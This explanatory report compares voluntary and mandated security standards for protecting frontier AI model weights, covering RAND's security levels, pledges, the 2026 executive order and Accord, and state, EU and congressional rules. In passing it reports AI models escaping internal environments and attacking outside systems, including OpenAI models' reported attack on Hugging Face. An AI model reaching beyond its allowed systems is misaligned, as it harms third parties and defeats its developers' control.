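# Voluntary and Mandated Security Standards for Frontier AI Developers

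## What has to be protected, and how to recognise a gain in security

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train models at or near the highest capability of the time. A finished model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Criminals, dishonest employees and foreign intelligence services have reason to want these files. Security standards are written requirements meant to make the files harder to steal. Companies have adopted some standards by choice, governments have imposed others, and some bind only companies that take a certain contract or certificate. People disagree about which kind protects the files best, and this is hard to settle, partly because a successful theft may leave no trace.

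### Model weights

A language model uses a very long list of numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples, and software adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. As NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, explains, the weights determine how the model behaves. Customers of a closed model don't receive the weights. They send text to the developer's servers through a web page or a programming interface (an API) and get text back.

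A model's weights contain the results of nearly all the expensive work that went into it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wanted to reproduce such a model legitimately would also need the data and research behind it. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but may be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

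Weights are easier to guard than architecture or training data. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. Weights run to terabytes, and most people who use a model at work don't need to read the raw files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen weight file gives the thief a capability he can use at once, whereas a stolen training technique is useful only to someone with the chips and engineers to apply it, though it may then be useful for several generations of models. Securing the weights therefore protects a particular model but does much less to stop a rival from learning how to build the next one.

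An attacker needs to steal only one copy of a model, because a copied file works exactly as well as the original. The developer therefore has to protect every copy it keeps, including those on the training cluster, in the research environment, on the machines that serve staff and the public, and sometimes on the premises of a customer who runs the model independently. If a forgotten copy sits on a poorly guarded server, an attacker can steal the model from there, however much the company spent on protecting the other copies.

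The developer also cannot undo a theft. NTIA was writing about companies that publish their weights on purpose, but a thief holds a copy just as someone who downloads published weights does. The developer cannot withdraw the thief's access or see what the thief does with the model. The thief can pass on copies and remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. Legal orders have some force against very large models, since these tend to run in commercial data centres that a court can reach, but they would have little effect on an intelligence service with its own data centre. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, based on press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

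Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) illustrates what holding a model's weights makes possible. The company, which hosts AI models for others to share, was investigating an attack on its own systems and asked commercial models to analyse the attackers' commands, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly published weights, on their own machines and did the analysis without any data leaving the company. Hugging Face had a legitimate purpose, but someone who steals a frontier model's weights can use the model for any purpose, and no provider can monitor that use or switch the model off.

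### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

Calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a level if it can likely stop attacks in that class.

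| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, fairly regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person with tools of his own, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, a watch on every copy, compulsory outside reviews |
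| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that make copying hard, sign-off by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with legal cover and intercepted communications | Hardware limits on outgoing data, staged attempts to steal the weights, vetting of investors |
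| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware |

The levels are cumulative but unevenly spaced. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. Insiders first appear at OC3, so a company at SL2 may keep out most opportunistic hackers and still lose its weights to a disgruntled researcher. OC4 and OC5 cover state-level attackers, who have large budgets, long horizons and the means to recruit or coerce staff. SL5 is defined more cautiously than the lower levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by such attackers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

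To decide which controls belong at which security level, the researchers listed 38 ways of gaining access to model weights, in nine categories. Four categories concern ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them altogether. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model from its answers. The rest are unusual access to data or networks (eavesdropping, for example), physical entry, the supply chain, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for its feasibility for each class of attacker, and a countermeasure generally went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but within reach of states, so a company that plans only for criminals can overlook them.

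Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another; perfect patching, for example, does not protect against a bribed engineer. The upper levels therefore also require independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on the size of the weights. A model's answers are much smaller than its weights, so a cap built into the hardware can let answers through while making it slow to copy all the weights. At an illustrative cap of one megabyte per second, copying out one terabyte would take more than eleven days, which gives the defenders time to notice. Some of the experts thought such caps extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

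Such disagreement is typical at the top of the scale. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 controls would stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND therefore said its lists of controls were benchmarks for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company could install everything on the SL4 list and still fail to stop an OC4 attacker. The scale remains in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept both the attacker classes and the levels in 2026, using the label WSL for weights. Its weakness may be that it measures attackers in human terms, by staff, months and dollars, when AI agents can now attack on their own. OpenAI's models did so in the Hugging Face case described in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott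 and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Voluntary, opt-in and mandated standards

The same list of controls can have different degrees of legal force. A voluntary commitment is a security promise that a company can drop or rewrite without breaking a law or contract that requires it. An opt-in standard binds only companies that choose a contract, certificate or membership that requires it. A mandated standard is a legal requirement for every company within its scope.

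The guidance on passwords and logins from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can illustrate both voluntary and opt-in standards. *Counting the costs*, an Atlantic Council think-tank study of cybersecurity statistics, notes that many businesses voluntarily use this guidance as a starting point. NIST also prescribes practices for federal contractors, which are opt-in because a firm accepts them by choosing to take the contract. The Federal Communications Commission's rules on data breaches are a mandate on companies, since a telecommunications carrier has to report a breach whether or not it ever agreed to do so.

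These are points on a range, and real arrangements fall between them. If one customer buys most of what an industry sells, a standard written into that customer's contracts is mandatory in practice. Conversely, if a law accepts self-attestation (a company's own statement that it meets the standard) and no one checks, a company that ignores the law runs little more risk than one that quietly drops a voluntary pledge. A mandate may also do better than a pledge merely because it lists better controls, so a fair comparison has to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of legal force.

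### Security uplift

A standard's value depends on how much theft it prevents. If p₀ is the chance that someone steals a developer's weights in a given year without the standard, and p₁ is the chance with it, the security uplift is p₀ − p₁. NTIA used the same logic for open models when it counted only the "marginal" risk that open weights add to the risk already posed by closed models and other technologies.

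p₀ is hard to estimate because nobody observes the world without the standard. If a law requires multifactor login and every developer already uses it, compliance is complete and the uplift is zero. If a pledge brings a control forward by two years, its uplift lasts for those two years. The Atlantic Council gives an example from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files for payment. The US government stepped up its operations against ransomware gangs, and Microsoft's figures then appeared to show attacks nearly tripling. The operations may have failed, or attacks might have quadrupled without them. The gangs may also have moved on to easier victims, which would have protected some firms without reducing the total. This last possibility matters for model weights because a thief who wants a frontier model may not care which developer it comes from.

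How much a standard improves security also depends on which attackers it stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals have a 10% chance of stealing a developer's weights this year and a foreign state, acting independently, has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one theft is then 28%. A standard that stops the criminals but not the state would lower it to 20%, a real gain that still leaves most of the risk.

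Four kinds of evidence bear on uplift. From weakest to strongest they are written policy, installed controls, resistance in penetration tests, and thefts avoided.

A written policy is easy to find and compare, and it shows what a company intends or what a law requires, but it may not describe what anyone does. US federal agencies have long worked under a binding information-security law. Yet *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that inspectors general judged the security programmes of 15 out of 23 civilian agencies ineffective.

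Installed controls are better evidence because they show that someone has acted. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) classes figures such as the percentage of systems with up-to-date patches as measures of implementation, separate from measures of effectiveness, which show whether a control has the desired result. A control can sometimes reduce security. The Atlantic Council recounts that NIST's former advice to use complicated passwords and change them often made accounts easier to break into, because users rotated between similar passwords and added "123!" to the end, and attackers learned the habit.

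Statistics about controls can also mislead when they ignore differences in threat and exposure. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, shows that simple correlations can link higher security spending, or installing updates, with more break-ins. A likely reason is that firms with more to steal attract more attacks and also spend more on defence. Studies that account for threat and exposure find that better security goes with fewer compromises, most clearly when they measure security in several ways at once. Comparing an industry with mandatory standards to one with voluntary standards can mislead in the same way, because legislators tend to regulate the industries that attackers already target.

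A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find out whether its defences hold. It measures resistance directly, and RAND's scale requires harder tests at higher levels. SL3 calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to designs and code, and SL4 adds staged attempts to get the weights out. A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a small team steals the weights in three weeks, the defences are bad, but a failed attempt is only some evidence of resistance to OC2 and perhaps OC3 attackers, and very little evidence of resistance to a thousand specialists with a billion dollars. Tests also leave out some methods that real attackers could use, such as threatening an engineer's family.

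Everyone wants to know how many thefts a standard prevents, but almost nobody can count them. If, again with invented numbers, a standard halves the yearly chance of theft at each of five developers from 4% to 2%, the chance of no thefts in five years is about 60% with the standard and 36% without it. Five years without a theft would therefore be only weak evidence for the standard, even though it had halved the risk. A single theft would be equally weak evidence against it. With so few thefts, luck strongly affects the count, and a careless firm may avoid theft because attackers overlook it.

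The arithmetic above also assumes that every theft comes to light. Thieves usually copy data and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing. The Atlantic Council calls such cases "silent failures". Attackers who hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software in March 2020 went undiscovered until that December. According to RAND, most persistent state intrusions run for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If outsiders learn of only three thefts in ten, the chance of a spotless public record in the example rises to about 86% with the standard and 74% without it, so a spotless record is almost no evidence that the standard works.

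Small intrusions are far more common than stolen weights, so there are more of them to count, but the number reported depends on how many happen, how many the victims notice and how many they pass on. If intrusions fall from 100 to 50 while the share that victims notice and report rises from 20% to 60%, reports go up from 20 to 30. Something similar may explain the US federal figures for fiscal 2023, when agencies reported 32,211 incidents, up from 29,319 the year before. Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024) notes that agencies had also become better at detecting and classifying attacks, and the two effects cannot be separated from the totals alone. Incident counts are also affected by changes in the number of potential targets. The Atlantic Council cites a 2015 study in which Eric Jardine adjusted cybercrime figures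 for the growth of the internet, and most of them then improved or at least got no worse.

Incident counts tend to make mandated standards look worse than voluntary ones, because mandates often bring a duty to report. An industry that moves from voluntary to compulsory rules may therefore record more incidents while suffering fewer. Schroeder and colleagues treat an incident database as suspect when only a few units report to it or when reporting practices differ between organisations. Anyone looking for a trend in such numbers first needs to check whether the duty to report changed along with the security rules.

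## The pledges and laws on weight security in force in late 2026

None of the main pledges and laws covering frontier developers in late 2026 sets a minimum level on RAND's scale for weight security. The European Union requires an "adequate" level of protection. California requires large developers to publish and follow a security policy but lets them decide what it contains. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary commitments, and the newest, the White House Accord of September 2026, covers model behavior but apparently doesn't address model theft.

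### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House. In the third, they promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards and to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property. That meant limiting access to people whose jobs require it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and keeping the weights in a suitably secure environment. Eight more companies made similar promises that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

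The third commitment requires a company's insider programme to match the protection it gives its other valuable secrets, so a firm that is careless with trade secrets could keep the promise and still be careless with weights. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those, such as GPT-4, that were already public in mid-2023, and they provided for no inspector or penalty. The companies meant them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and nobody has settled whether California's law or the EU's now counts as such.

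The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, went further. The signatories included most of the 2023 group, as well as xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. They repeated the promise on cybersecurity and insider threats, and also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and describe the measures for staying below them, including "robust security controls" for unreleased weights. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

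On paper, that last promise would stop a developer from training a model it could not guard, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. The signatories promised some public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, but they exempted sensitive information, which can easily include descriptions of weight security.

A company can lawfully abandon either pledge, but lying about one is riskier. US consumer protection law forbids deceptive commercial statements, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a false claim about security as deceptive. A company that openly withdrew its promise before relaxing its security would therefore be much safer from such a case than one that relaxed its security but kept the promise on its website.

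### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order on advanced AI (reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026) includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries in its statement of policy, but its operative sections do not require developers to protect weights. They direct agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

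Much of the order deals with the cyber defence of government systems and critical infrastructure. It protects developers' own models only by attaching cybersecurity and insider-risk conditions to the government's access. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains that these protections matter to developers who fear that a model under government review could leak through a disclosure request or espionage. The protections are useful because each additional point of access must be guarded, but they don't cover the copies in the developer's own data centres. A developer also couldn't sue under the order if an agency were careless, because the closing provisions rule out any enforceable right against the government.

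Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* concludes that the framework's force will depend on whether Congress later ties the review to procurement or export rules. Defence procurement already has its own AI security rules, which bind contractors.

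In September, outsiders could not judge the framework's security conditions because the White House had not published it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to the president on 9 September, asked the administration to release the framework and objected to a confidential process for giving the government early access.

One part of the order bears on theft by directing the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That would cover a criminal who used an AI agent to steal a developer's weights, provided that the authorities could identify and reach him. An intelligence officer working from his own country would face little risk of prosecution.

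### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

The Accord is a two-page joint commitment by President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, describes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models act as their developers intend). An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

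Theft of weights appears neither in that account nor in the summary of the same text in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Cybersecurity appears next to biological and chemical threats, but as something a model might endanger. The companies also promise to ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that wording to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of models that reached outside systems during tests. Keeping the promise would make attacks by runaway models on other developers' servers less likely, but it wouldn't affect attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

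An auditor could still examine weight security if a company counted it among its controls, but the published accounts describe no requirement for the company to do so. The auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are meant to operate.

The signatories set dates in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The January standards could bring weight security into the Accord, but they are internal, so each company will decide whether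 to include it.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it, and that Trump left out the FTC, the body best placed to act on a broken public promise, when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord leaves room to turn the four layers into law later.

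### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on 1 January 2026. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Because the model definition is based on computing power rather than capability, a developer that found a much more efficient way to train could produce a model worth stealing without crossing the computing threshold.

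A large developer has to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". Among other things, the framework must describe how the company uses cybersecurity practices to keep insiders and outsiders from modifying or transferring unreleased weights. The company may redact details that would help an attacker. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

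SB 53 thus makes a company's own policy enforceable without setting a minimum for what the policy contains. Suppose one large developer publishes a modest policy of multifactor login and access logs, roughly SL1 on RAND's scale, and carries it out fully. Another promises hardware limits on outgoing data at all its sites, an SL4 measure, but installs them at only half. The second company's weights are probably much safer, yet it is the one in breach. A cautious lawyer would advise both to promise less. But customers, journalists and rivals can read the frameworks, and a very thin one would look bad. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance, which makes a published promise more informative than a purely voluntary pledge.

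SB 53 does not require routine inspections of weight security. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, and all frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to it, normally within 15 days. But unauthorised access to weights or theft of them counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a model and used it without killing or injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report it. California's incident figures will therefore be nearly useless for counting thefts, even if every company obeys the law.

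Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. RAND puts the cost of training GPT-4 alone at $78 million, so for the biggest companies the fine matters less than the publicity and the discovery of internal documents that a lawsuit might bring. As of early December 2026, the attorney general appears to have announced no penalty over weight security. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on California's computer fraud law and also cite SB 53, but the case is not about a failure to guard weights.

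New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The earlier bill, on the New York State Senate's website, centred on "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It required large developers to describe reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. It also required them to report the theft of weights if the theft gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt.

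The amended act requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. None of this applies until 1 January 2027, so the act cannot be enforced yet.

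### The European Union

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that publishes a security policy and follows it still breaches Article 55 if the policy is inadequate. The act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, explicitly mention model theft and securing weights.

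"Adequate" is vague, but the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. They all have the same legal duty, but signatories can point to the Code as their way of meeting it, while Meta has to satisfy the regulator by other means. Because the duty applies to both groups, comparing signatories with non-signatories would not show what happens without a mandate.

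Each signatory defines a "security goal", which names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. On RAND's scale this minimum is near SL3, the first level that deals with insiders. A company must also plan for state-level attackers if they are "expected", and a developer of a leading model would find it hard to argue that they are not.

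The signatory must then install measures that meet its goal. An appendix lists the expected ones, including a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encryption, background checks on people with access, and attacks by the signatory's own testers on its networks and premises. A signatory may substitute other measures if they achieve the same end. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a more capable one is free.

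The Code's reporting rules also differ from California's. A signatory has five days to tell the European Commission's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including the copying of its weights, whether or not anyone has been injured. A regulator should therefore hear about any theft the company notices, though undetected thefts will still go unreported.

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to fix problems. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission appears to have announced no fine over weight security so far, though four months is too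 short a time to conclude much from that.

### Export controls on an Anthropic model

The federal government has used mandatory measures as well as voluntary ones. In June 2026, the month of the executive order, it used export controls against an Anthropic model. The National (2026) observed that month that the White House had readily regulated Anthropic despite its stated commitment to deregulation. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April, when Anthropic announced the cyber abilities of its Mythos model, amount to a de facto licensing regime. It argues that this contradicts the order's clause against mandatory licensing.

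Export controls are binding, and wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. They restrict where a company may send a controlled item and who may receive it, but they do not govern how well the company guards it at home. They could help indirectly by keeping copies of a model out of poorly protected data centres abroad, but a developer could comply fully and still have its weights stolen in the United States.

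The US government has tried to control weights this way before. In January 2025, the Commerce Department created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The 2026 action targeted one company's model, so it set no general standard for other developers.

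### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act covers weight security more extensively than any other federal bill. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House with four co-sponsors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begun to, would be a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer would also have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. For a "very large" one, those thresholds would be $5 billion and $10 billion.

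Under the bill, large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that covers the cybersecurity of weights, as in California. A new under secretary of commerce would also have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks. These could be a security level for weights or a list of headings, depending on who writes them. An independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted report. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether their safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

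The FRONTIER Act, a bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any modification or exfiltration of them, as a critical safety incident. It drops California's condition that someone must have died or been hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would bind the developer and would not affect a stolen copy.

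In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The federal duties appear to improve weight security on paper because they are stricter than California's, but if the federal minimum requirements prove weak, states could not add to them.

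LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would have had GAO, Congress's audit office, examine the security measures that protect model weights. This review would have added to the scarce outside evidence on installed controls. The FRONTIER Act omits it and instead has GAO report on the market for verification organisations. IAPP's *A view from DC* traces the draft's emphasis on independent audits to the Illinois bill.

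Other proposals mention weights briefly. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill that would make developers hand over code, training data and weights for federal evaluation on request. Officials could then test the models directly, but spies could steal the government's copies. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June lists theft by certain foreign nations and the copying of model weights among the risks of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed federal legislation. OpenAI's proposal would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

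### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is covered | Duty on weights | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 (voluntary) | 15 companies by September 2023 | Limit access, detect insider threats, store securely | Nobody | No set penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | 16 companies at launch | Publish a framework that includes weight security | Mainly the company | No set penalty |
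| Executive order, June 2026 (voluntary) | Developers that choose to take part | None for the developer's own storage | Not applicable | Nothing |
| White House Accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Six companies | None in published accounts | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No enforcement mechanism |
| Export controls, June 2026 (mandatory) | One Anthropic model | Limits on transfer, not a storage standard | Federal government | Civil or criminal penalties |
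| California SB 53 (mandatory) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a security policy and follow it | No routine inspection; attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (mandatory from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Publish a security policy and follow it | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
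| EU AI Act (mandatory; Code optional) | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Reach an "adequate" level of protection | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, not in force) | Large frontier developers, with extra duties for the largest | Publish and follow a policy that meets federal minimums | Annual auditor; verification organisation for the largest | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

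## The case for voluntary standards

Supporters of voluntary standards think a developer will guard its weights best if it chooses its own controls. The Trump administration is the most powerful of these supporters. In his June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the president credited America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, asked Congress to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI, to rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards", and to stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress did all this, the security of weights in the United States would depend mainly on developers' own standards, their contracts and general law.

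David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026, argues bluntly for voluntary action. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, he told them to go ahead and slow down, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He objected to their asking for an approval process and antitrust relief in return. By the same reasoning, a developer that wants better security can buy it without waiting for Congress.

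Sacks also argues that a regulator would cause delays. He called it "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'*, quotes his prediction of "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", which he argues would handicap the United States against China. This objection applies more to rules about releasing models than to rules about storing them, since a company can release a model while inspectors check its servers. Strict storage rules could still slow research, for example by requiring companies to keep model weights on an isolated network.

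Sacks also suspects the motives of companies that ask for regulation. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) quotes his charge that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules its smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that many of the rules the company has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs.

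The argument from cost can hold even if voluntary standards protect weights less well than mandates, because a government could accept weaker security in exchange for faster development. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes roughly this trade-off, rating self-regulation "low" for the security it achieves and "high" for sparing industry a burden. These ratings are judgements, and the researchers found too little public data to conclude firmly which kind of regime secures companies best. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out a stronger claim, that voluntary standards can protect weights as well as mandates or better, and five arguments support it.

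The largest developers now make this case with reservations. Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" in September's White House Accord, but Basu reports that Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day in early December.

### Developers already want to protect their property

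Mitch and colleagues present this argument against government intervention: a developer's weights are valuable property, and companies spend money to protect such property, so developers will secure their weights without a law. They add that developers also have their reputations to protect.

Both premises are plausible, but they don't determine how much security a developer will buy. A company compares the cost of a control with its own expected loss, which leaves out harm to everyone else. In a hypothetical example, a control costs $30 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the control saves it $20 million a year on average and isn't worth buying to the developer. If the theft would also cost other people $4 billion, the control saves $100 million a year in total, and the public would want the developer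 to buy it.

A developer whose weights are stolen may also lose less than their value suggests, because it keeps its copy and can still sell access. A competitor that openly ran the stolen model would take customers, but an intelligence service that used it quietly might take none. Developers could therefore have the weakest commercial reason to guard against some of the most dangerous thieves.

Sacks responds that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. If courts made a developer pay for the damage done with its stolen model, it would have to take the $4 billion in the example into account. But liability is a legal duty, so a system that relies on it isn't purely voluntary. Liability also works poorly for stolen weights. A victim would have to find out that a stolen model was involved, trace it to its developer and persuade a court to hold the company responsible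 for a criminal's actions. And a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Constantin points out that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove negligence. They would still have to trace the harm, and product law is poorly suited to a stolen copy that the developer never put on the market.

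The property argument depends on how much harm a theft would do to outsiders. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggests that fears of AI harming people are overblown: "I think this is becoming a panic." If he is right, the company itself would bear most of the loss, and the argument nearly succeeds. Mitch and colleagues likewise think that a belief in catastrophic risk may justify government-led rules, while a milder view of the risk may justify industry-led ones.

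### Developers know their own systems

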